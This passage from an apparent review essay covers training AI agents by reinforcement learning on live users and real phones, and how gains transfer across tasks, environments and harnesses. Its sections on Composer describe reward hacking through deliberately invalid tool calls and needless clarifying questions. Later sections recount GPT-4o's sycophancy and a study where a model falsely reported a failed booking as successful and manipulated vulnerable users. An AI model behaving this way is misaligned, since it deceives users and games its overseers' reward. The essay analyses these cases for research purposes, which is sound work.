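Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the test, the starting rates or the margins of error. They also don't say whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. Random variation is probably not the main concern, given Cursor's size. For example, if 70% of edits normally stayed in the code, about 13,000 independent edits per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a relative rise of 2.28%.

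The meaning of the measures is less certain. An edit may stay because it is right, or because nobody has looked at it again. The share of edits that stay also rises if the model attempts only safe ones. And the test didn't include a comparison with the same amount of extra training in sandboxes, so we can't tell whether Composer learned anything from real users that it couldn't have learned in a sandbox.

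### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer learned to exploit two loopholes in the live reward. At first, Cursor discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded attempts received no negative reward. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 10% chance of success, an attempt with only valid calls earns −0.8 on average, while one with an invalid call is discarded and receives no penalty.

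Discarded attempts don't enter the update, so training never reinforced the broken calls directly. Instead, it probably made valid calls less likely on hard tasks, where they often ended in failure, and so made the alternatives, including broken calls, more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

In the second loophole, Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of the reward depends on the edits the model makes, so it could not lose points for code it didn't write. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking worse than editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilized the editing rate.

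Both loopholes resemble Tab's reward, which is 0 when Tab does nothing. That suits Tab because a programmer loses little when it makes no suggestion. But when a user asks an agent to fix a bug, a broken call or a needless question leaves the bug unfixed.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but harder for a model to get away with. In a sandbox, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users need working code and will object if they don't get it, so each attempted hack serves as a kind of bug report.

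In Tan and colleagues' experiments, a simulated user gave partial credit for plain text saved under a Word document's file name, and models increasingly exploited this during training. The researchers had to add a program that gave invalid files a score of 0. A person would have noticed the problem when trying to open the file.

However, the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, and reward hacking occurs when it doesn't. Cursor caught even the needless questions by monitoring the model's behaviour rather than relying on user reports.

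OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how user approval can mislead a developer. In April 2025, an update to the model in ChatGPT made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward, together with changes involving memory and newer data, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings may therefore not have been the only cause.

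Before release, the update did well in automatic evaluations, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback in the update.

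The episode supports Cursor's claim only in part. Users' reactions in the A/B test hid the problem, and wider use exposed it only after OpenAI had released the update to everyone. The company took about two days after the full release to recognize the problem, using signals that included user feedback, and then withdrew the update.

A model can also learn to deceive only some users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an early open model, on ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, a training method that can learn from separate positive and negative examples, so it doesn't need several attempts at the same request.

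In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to cast doubt on the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened.

In another setting, users asked for advice about harmful habits. Most rated sound advice highly, but a few rewarded the model for encouraging the habit. The background information described these few as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their habits while behaving normally with everyone else. An average satisfaction score would reveal little about this behaviour, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often missed it.

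Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved scores on safety tests, which could create false confidence. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The researchers had designed the simulated users' ratings to be exploitable, so the experiments show that a model can learn this behaviour but don't measure how often it would happen with real users.

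The booking example shows where Cursor's claim is weakest. Users can penalize only what they notice before the system calculates the reward. Suppose Composer fixes the date bug by silently changing 29 February to 28 February. The program no longer crashes, the user is satisfied, and the edit stays in the code. Users may not notice the wrong birthdays until months later, after training has rewarded the edit.

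### Learning from corrections

A rating shows only how well an attempt went, whereas a user's correction also shows what the model should have written. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a code-completion model on such corrections. The model runs in CodeBuddy, a programming assistant with more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who made an average of 273 requests each per day.

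When a programmer requests a completion, Echo records the code immediately before and after the cursor. It then tracks the text between them until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. The text that remains is the programmer's own solution, even if it began as an accepted suggestion. It may be far longer than one useful suggestion, so another language model cuts it down to the part needed at the time of the request. Further checks remove faulty code and examples where it is unclear whether the model should have suggested anything.

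Echo trains on the result by supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. Over five months, as the developers improved this process, the acceptance rate at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, which suggests the model hadn't merely learned the habits of Tencent's programmers.

Along with the acceptance rate, the share of all code that came from the model rose, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company and from 36.1% to 40.6% outside. The model had therefore become more useful as well as more selective, whereas a higher acceptance rate alone could mean only that it made fewer suggestions, as with Tab. The developers had to limit the training examples in which the right response was to suggest nothing, because too many made the model overly cautious. They used one such example for every ten with code, in a training set of 50,000.

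The final code isn't always a good example. Dong and colleagues note that it may be a quick workaround that the programmer intended to replace, and this matters more as the model improves. The method is also harder to extend to agents, because when a task takes days and involves many changes, it is difficult to tell which of the agent's actions the user was correcting.

### Training on physical phones

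Agents can train on live systems without involving customers. Mobile apps change often, interrupt the user with pop-ups and login requests, and depend on unreliable networks, so a sandbox can't reproduce them fully. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba, describes an agent trained partly on more than 100 physical phones with over 150 apps. The agent reads screenshots and operates the phone by tapping, typing and dragging.

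A scheduler monitors every phone, app, account and network connection. It assigns each task to a working combination of these and moves the task to another combination if something fails. Virtual screens let one phone run several apps at once for different attempts, which raised the phones' total output about twentyfold. Sandboxes still offer far more capacity, with up to 10,000 running in parallel.

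On a real phone, an attempt may fail because the agent tapped the wrong button or because the app had logged it out. A program usually can't determine which happened, since other companies' apps don't expose their internal state. Alibaba therefore uses a vision-language model to review the whole attempt and label it a success, a failure by the agent or a failure of the environment. After a confirmed environment failure, the scheduler stops using the affected device until a person inspects it. The team keeps validated attempts for training.

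This protects the agent from undeserved penalties, but it could reopen the loophole Composer found with broken tool calls. For example, if very fast tapping triggers a CAPTCHA (a test to block automated programs) and the judge attributes the interruption to the app, the agent avoids a penalty for an attempt it was likely to fail. The judge needs to recognize when the agent caused the interruption.

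Alibaba uses five such judges for evaluation and takes a majority vote. Their verdicts matched those of human experts on 92.8% of 666 attempts. By this measure, Qwen-UI-Agent succeeded on 92.2% of the tasks in MobileWorld-Real, Alibaba's own benchmark of 409 everyday tasks on real phones. The best competing model, Seed 2.1 Pro, scored 88.7%.

Users would probably see a lower success rate than the benchmark reports, because it excludes environment failures. It also avoids tasks that depend on a particular past order, shopping cart or bank card, since testers can't reliably restore these for repeat tests. So even testing on real phones leaves out some of the tasks where a mistake would matter most.

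Other developers combine phones and sandboxes. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learns mainly on physical phones, supplemented by sandboxes. The model completed 72.0% of tasks in RealMobile, Xiaomi's real-phone benchmark, and 78.9% in AndroidWorld, an established public benchmark. The tasks differ, so the 7-point difference doesn't measure a sim-to-real gap. *ClawGUI* (2026) provides open-source software for training on both physical and virtual phones, and identifies unstable environments as a main obstacle to such training.

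### Privacy, consent and mistakes on real tasks

Training on live use means collecting people's work. Echo's filters remove passwords and personal information from the code, and Dong and colleagues say the method requires thorough anonymization to protect users and companies' private code. Leaking private code is a serious risk because a model trained on one company's code could reproduce parts of it for another. Jackson and colleagues don't explain what Composer's users agree to, whether they can opt out, or how Cursor removes confidential material. They plan to adapt Composer to individual organizations, which would make it more important to keep each organization's data separate.

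Experiments on real tasks can also do damage, because reinforcement learning depends on trying different actions and a user may have to undo the bad ones. SRE limits this risk by running its extra attempts in copies, so only the first attempt can change the user's files. Qwen-UI-Agent can ask for confirmation before a payment or an action involving sensitive data, and can hand control to a person for a CAPTCHA. One stage of its training also penalizes incorrect sensitive actions.

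With fast updates, several versions can be trained on a faulty signal before developers recognize the problem. OpenAI took about two days after the full release to recognize GPT-4o's sycophancy, and a five-hour update cycle could produce nine new versions in that time. Cursor tests every version before release, but automatic tests failed to catch GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good. That requires people to spend time with each version, which is difficult when a new one is ready every five hours.

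## Transfer to new tasks and environments

Users will give an agent tasks, software and tools that were not in its training, whether it learned in a sandbox, in a simulation or from live use. Developers can't train on all of them, so the value of reinforcement learning depends heavily on how well its gains carry over to new ones.

### What can be new

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026) separates an environment from the tasks set in it. An environment consists of the possible states, the available actions, and the probability of each next state after an action. A task adds a reward, a starting state, a time limit and a rule for how much later rewards count. Fixing two bugs in the same program is therefore two tasks in one environment, while a web shop is another environment. The agent's harness can change while the task and the environment stay the same.

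| What is new | Example for an agent trained on the date bug | What the test must hold constant |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Another bug in the same program | Software, tools and harness |
| The environment | A web shop | Model, amount of training and, as far as possible, harness |
| The harness | The same bug in another company's coding tool | Task, software and verifier |

Each transfer test needs the same model's score from before training, because a high score in a new environment may only mean that the environment is easy. Tests in a new environment are the hardest to control. A web shop differs from household chores in its commands, its feedback and the background knowledge it requires, so if an agent trained on chores fails there, you can't tell from the score which difference caused the failure.

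### From easy tasks to hard ones

Xi and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in five text environments. The agent shops in WebShop, does household chores in ALFWorld, answers questions with a search engine in SearchQA, crafts Minecraft items in TextCraft, and finds and moves objects in a grid of rooms in BabyAI. They used GRPO with eight attempts per training task. Scores are out of 100 and averaged over eight attempts at each test task.

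The researchers first divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones, according to how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did on them. They then trained on one half and tested on both. The table gives that model's scores on the hard test tasks:

| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
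| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy WebShop tasks raised the score on hard ones by 60.1 points. Averaged over the five environments, training on easy tasks gave a gain of 39.7 points, nearly nine-tenths of the 45.0-point gain from training on hard tasks. The model probably learned how each environment works, such as which commands it accepts and where to find information. Attempts also became shorter, with the smaller model averaging 4.2 turns instead of 10.8 after training on easy BabyAI tasks.

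This is useful for developers because a task the model always fails gives no training signal. Xi and colleagues favour training on easy tasks before hard ones, but this order gave the best overall score in only five of ten cases (two models in each of five environments).

### From one environment to another

Xi and colleagues also trained each model in a single environment and tested it in all five. The table shows how far the 7-billion-parameter model's scores moved from their starting values. The training environment's own score is in bold:

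| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

On average, the larger model gained about 41 points in the environment it trained in (held-in) and 3.4 points in the others (held-out). The smaller model gained about 51 points held-in and 3.3 held-out. Across both models, 28 of the 40 held-out scores rose and 12 fell.

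Training in the other four environments raised the held-out BabyAI score by an average of 10.6 points but did not improve the held-out scores on SearchQA or ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues point out that SearchQA and ALFWorld accept only strictly valid actions and give little feedback. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so an agent that gets a command slightly wrong can't tell what to correct.

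The largest held-out gain was from SearchQA to WebShop, plausibly because training in SearchQA had taught the model to search for a few key details and pick out what mattered from the results. The untrained model had pasted the customer's whole request into the shop's search box and got irrelevant products. The gain from WebShop to SearchQA was much smaller, at 2.1 points.

Training in BabyAI cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. This can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36 after the same training. Xi and colleagues report no repeat training runs, so the drop could also be specific to one run.

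### Forgetting

A model trained in a new environment can lose what it learned in an earlier one. Xi and colleagues tested this with the 7-billion-parameter model in all 20 ordered pairs of environments. On average, training in the second environment lowered the score in the first by only 2.0 points. The WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3 after TextCraft training. The largest drop was in the TextCraft score, which fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after SearchQA training.

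However, training in the first environment generally didn't help the model in the second. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the final score in the second environment was lower than after training there alone, and the average over all pairs was 2.3 points lower. After ALFWorld, for example, the model scored 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 without the earlier training. The paper's summary, that sequential training matches or exceeds separate training, therefore somewhat overstates the results.

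Training order also affected scores in environments used in neither stage. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA led to a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order. BabyAI training also hurt WebShop performance when it came second, cutting a TextCraft-trained model's WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0.

Finally, the researchers compared training in all five environments one after another with training on a random mixture of them. The final scores were similar, although there was more forgetting on ALFWorld and SearchQA in the long sequences. Training on a mixture removes the need to choose an order, but these results suggest that a developer can add an environment later without restarting training.

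### Losses in other environments

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that training an agent by reinforcement learning in one environment usually lowered its scores in others. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) or SciWorld (simulated laboratory experiments) for 150 updates and repeated every run three times.

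The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers prepared two starting models. They trained the first with 20 reinforcement learning updates in WebShop, and the second with supervised learning on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and recorded attempts from ALFWorld and WebShop. When training started from the second model, all 12 held-out scores fell, by a little over 4 points on average.

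The two studies may disagree partly because of these preparations. Liu and colleagues' models had already trained in most of the test environments, so they had more to forget. The amount of training in the first environment may also matter. After 20 updates in WebShop, the first starting model scored 34.4% there, and later training in ALFWorld or Sokoban cut that score to about 15%. Xi and colleagues trained their model in the first environment until its score stopped improving, and it forgot far less.

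### Rich states and long plans

Some training environments did less damage than others, and Liu and colleagues looked for properties that might explain this. They measured the richness of state information as the average number of characters in a state. As a measure of planning complexity, they used the average number of steps in an attempt, counting every failure as the maximum of 50. Both figures come from 128 attempts per environment by the second starting model. The last two columns show how that model's success rates changed, in percentage points:

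| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Change in training environment | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

SciWorld and Sokoban, which have both long states and long attempts, did the least damage. But with only four environments, many explanations could fit. ALFWorld's attempts are almost as long as SciWorld's, and the measure of attempt length depends on how often this particular model fails, because failures count as 50 steps.

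How much the model learned could also explain the difference, because it gained the most in ALFWorld and also lost the most elsewhere. To test this, the researchers trained it longer in Sokoban, until its gain there reached 68.4 points. Its average loss elsewhere grew to 4.7 points, the same as after training in WebShop but still less than after ALFWorld. The amount learned therefore seems to explain some of the difference, but not all of it.

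The realism of the training environment mattered less than one might expect. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, yet training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved more of the SciWorld score (13.0%) than training in ALFWorld did (10.0%). The Qwen team's agents also improved at searching the real web after practising in fictional worlds.

### Adding irrelevant text

Liu and colleagues then changed one of the two properties by adding text unrelated to the goal to half of the training attempts. An agent doing a household chore might read that the wall is blue, or that a monitor is showing a random page from an online shop. The task, the valid actions and the reward stayed the same.

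The table shows average success rates in the held-out environments, calculated from the published scores:

| Starting model | Trained in | Before | After ordinary training | After training with irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ALFWorld | 23.5% | 14.6% | 17.5% |
| First | WebShop | 19.2% | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| First | Sokoban | 30.1% | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| Second | ALFWorld | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
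| Second | WebShop | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
| Second | Sokoban | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

The extra text raised the average in all six cases but never restored it to its starting level. For the first starting model, the paper's scores show an improvement over ordinary training of 20% to 30%, not the 33% to 43% it reports. Some individual scores also got worse, including Sokoban in two of the runs from the first model.

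The researchers changed only the text and repeated the runs, so the experiment is good evidence that adding irrelevant text can improve transfer. It is weaker evidence for their broader claim that rich state information is the cause. The added text also varied at random, so the benefit may come from variation, as in domain randomization, rather than from length. Adding the same irrelevant paragraph to every state would help separate the two. The researchers didn't alter planning complexity, so the evidence that it affects transfer is still only a correlation across four environments.

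Supervised training also helped the models keep their performance in the environments it covered, but made them more likely to lose it in the one it left out. After Sokoban training, the WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0% for the first starting model but only from 38.3% to 34.0% for the second. After WebShop training, the Sokoban score stayed level for the first model but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% for the second, whose supervised examples had not included Sokoban.

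The other choice was whether the model wrote out its reasoning before acting. After training in ALFWorld, the second model scored 30.5% in WebShop with reasoning and 1.0% without it. Performance in the training environment sometimes improved without reasoning, so a developer who checked only that score could miss the drop elsewhere. The researchers switched reasoning off in both training and testing, so some of the drop may come from testing without reasoning rather than training without it.

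### Transfer to a new harness

In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the harness while keeping the tasks and environment constant. They divided the harness into five parts: the system prompt, the tools, the observation format, how earlier conversation is handled, and the required workflow. Each part had three versions, which gave $3^5 = 243$ possible harnesses. One version of the tools, for example, gave them meaningless names and added others that did nothing.

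From these, they chose 18 for training so that every pair of versions from two different parts appeared together exactly twice. They trained one copy of a model in a single harness and another in the 18, with the same number of updates. The table shows a 30-billion-parameter model's scores on ClawGym-Bench, a set of office-style tasks that were not in the training data:

| Tested in | Before training | Trained in one harness | Trained in 18 harnesses |
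|---|---|---|---|
| The harness used for single-harness training | – | 59.8 | 59.6 |
| 18 other harnesses from the 243 | 34.8 | 48.1 | 58.6 |
| Claude Code | 37.6 | 46.0 | 49.6 |

The agent trained in one harness lost almost 12 points when the harness changed, although the tasks were the same. Training in 18 harnesses removed most of this loss and barely lowered the score in the original harness. The benefit was smaller in Claude Code, a commercial product that is less like the training harnesses. Even so, the model averaged 41.2 over three benchmarks in Claude Code after training in the 18 simple harnesses, compared with 36.3 after training in OpenClaw, a complete agent platform.

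Training in more harnesses didn't always help. A 4-billion-parameter model's ClawGym-Bench score in unseen harnesses was 37.3 after training in one harness, 48.8 after three and 52.8 after the chosen 18. Training in 18 harnesses picked at random gave 47.9. Training in all 243 gave a lower score than the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the harnesses used in the test. Each run had 38,400 attempts, which is about 2,100 per harness with 18 harnesses and fewer than 160 with 243.

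### Composer 2

Cursor's Composer 2 is a much larger case. It started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives scores for both models in Cursor's harness, as well as the scores that Kimi's developer reports:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, developer's figure | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's harness | Composer 2, Cursor's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
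| CursorBench | – | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 50.8 | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0 | 65.1 | 73.7 |

In Cursor's harness, the gain was largest on CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark, whose tasks are the most like those Composer was trained for. It was 25.3 points there, compared with 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual.

The harness may account for some of these gains. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored only 0.7 points higher than the score Kimi K2.5's developer reported for that model. Much of the 8.6-point gain could come from learning to use Cursor's tools, although the two tests may have differed in other ways. Cursor doesn't report scores for Composer 2 in another company's harness, so these results show transfer to new tasks in a familiar harness.

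Reinforcement learning doesn't explain all of Composer 2's gain either, because Cursor first trained the model further on code. In a trial with a smaller Qwen model, more code training led to higher rewards after identical reinforcement learning. Composer 2's scores did keep rising during reinforcement learning, but Cursor doesn't report how much of the total gain came from each stage.

### The number of training environments

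*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that training on more tasks in one environment optimizes only the score in that environment, whereas training across environments optimizes the average score over all of them, much as domain randomization does for different settings. This doesn't show how many environments are worth using when training experience is limited.

In several experiments, models did better when trained in more environments. In *Agent World Model* (2026), training in 10 generated environments made a model much worse on outside tests, while training in 100 improved it and training in 526 improved it further. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of environments to 1,978 and raised the average score over four domains from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after about 500 environments. In *EnvFactory* (2026), three models with 1.7 to 8 billion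 parameters improved as the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85.

Adding environments usually adds tasks too, so these results don't isolate the effect of variety. *Agent World Model*'s full collection has about ten tasks per environment. At that rate, a run with 10 environments would have only about 100 tasks, few enough for the agent to memorize. *Agent-World*'s starting figure of 18.4% is with no training environments, so its overall gain includes the benefit of training at all.

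In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better on unfamiliar mathematics when trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments than when trained on 25,000 real programming problems. The problems themselves also differed, so this is only indirect evidence that a variety of environments improves transfer.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, held the total number of attempts constant. They collected 200 visual puzzles and games and kept 30 for testing. Every main run used 7,680 training examples with 16 attempts each, or 122,880 attempts in all. As they added environments, scores went up and down instead of rising steadily. The table shows results in the 30 held-out environments, some of which need a single answer and others several turns:

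| Training environments | 4 billion parameters: single answer | 4 billion parameters: several turns | 8 billion parameters: single answer | 8 billion parameters: several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30, random within categories | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30, chosen by ability | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

With the total number of attempts held equal, training on more environments did not reliably help. Compared with 30 randomly chosen environments, using all 170 gave slightly worse results on single-answer tasks and slightly better results on tasks with several turns. Choosing the 30 carefully made a larger difference than using all 170.

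To choose environments, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 break recorded attempts into abilities, such as identifying a target's position. Their method repeatedly adds the environment that contributes the most new abilities, while penalizing environments that resemble or conflict with those already chosen. Two environments conflict if their gradients point in opposing directions, so an update that helps with one tends to harm the other. Without the conflict penalty, the smaller model scored 6.8 on multi-turn tasks, lower than before training.

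With a fixed total, adding environments also reduces the number of examples in each, from 256 with 30 environments to about 45 with 170. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment that kept 256 examples per environment. The held-out success rate peaked at 36.4% with 60 environments and fell to 23.6% with 160, despite the extra data. These rates are much higher than those in the main experiment, so the two sets don't seem comparable. But the decline suggests that having too few examples per environment wasn't the only problem.

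These were small models playing visual games. This section's experiments on the number of environments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't show whether a much larger model would benefit more from variety.

Conflict between environments may also depend on whether they are presented as text or images. Zhu and colleagues prepared six puzzles in both formats, then compared one model trained on all six with separate models trained on one each. Mixed training lowered the average score from 70.4% to 69.5% with text and from 48.4% to 43.2% with images. They describe this as negative transfer, but under their fixed budget the mixed model trained only a sixth as much on each puzzle. The small loss with text may even indicate positive transfer. For instance, training on rotating a grid of numbers raised the score for reading a grid in a spiral by 16.8 points, almost as much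 as the 17.5 points from training on the spiral task itself.
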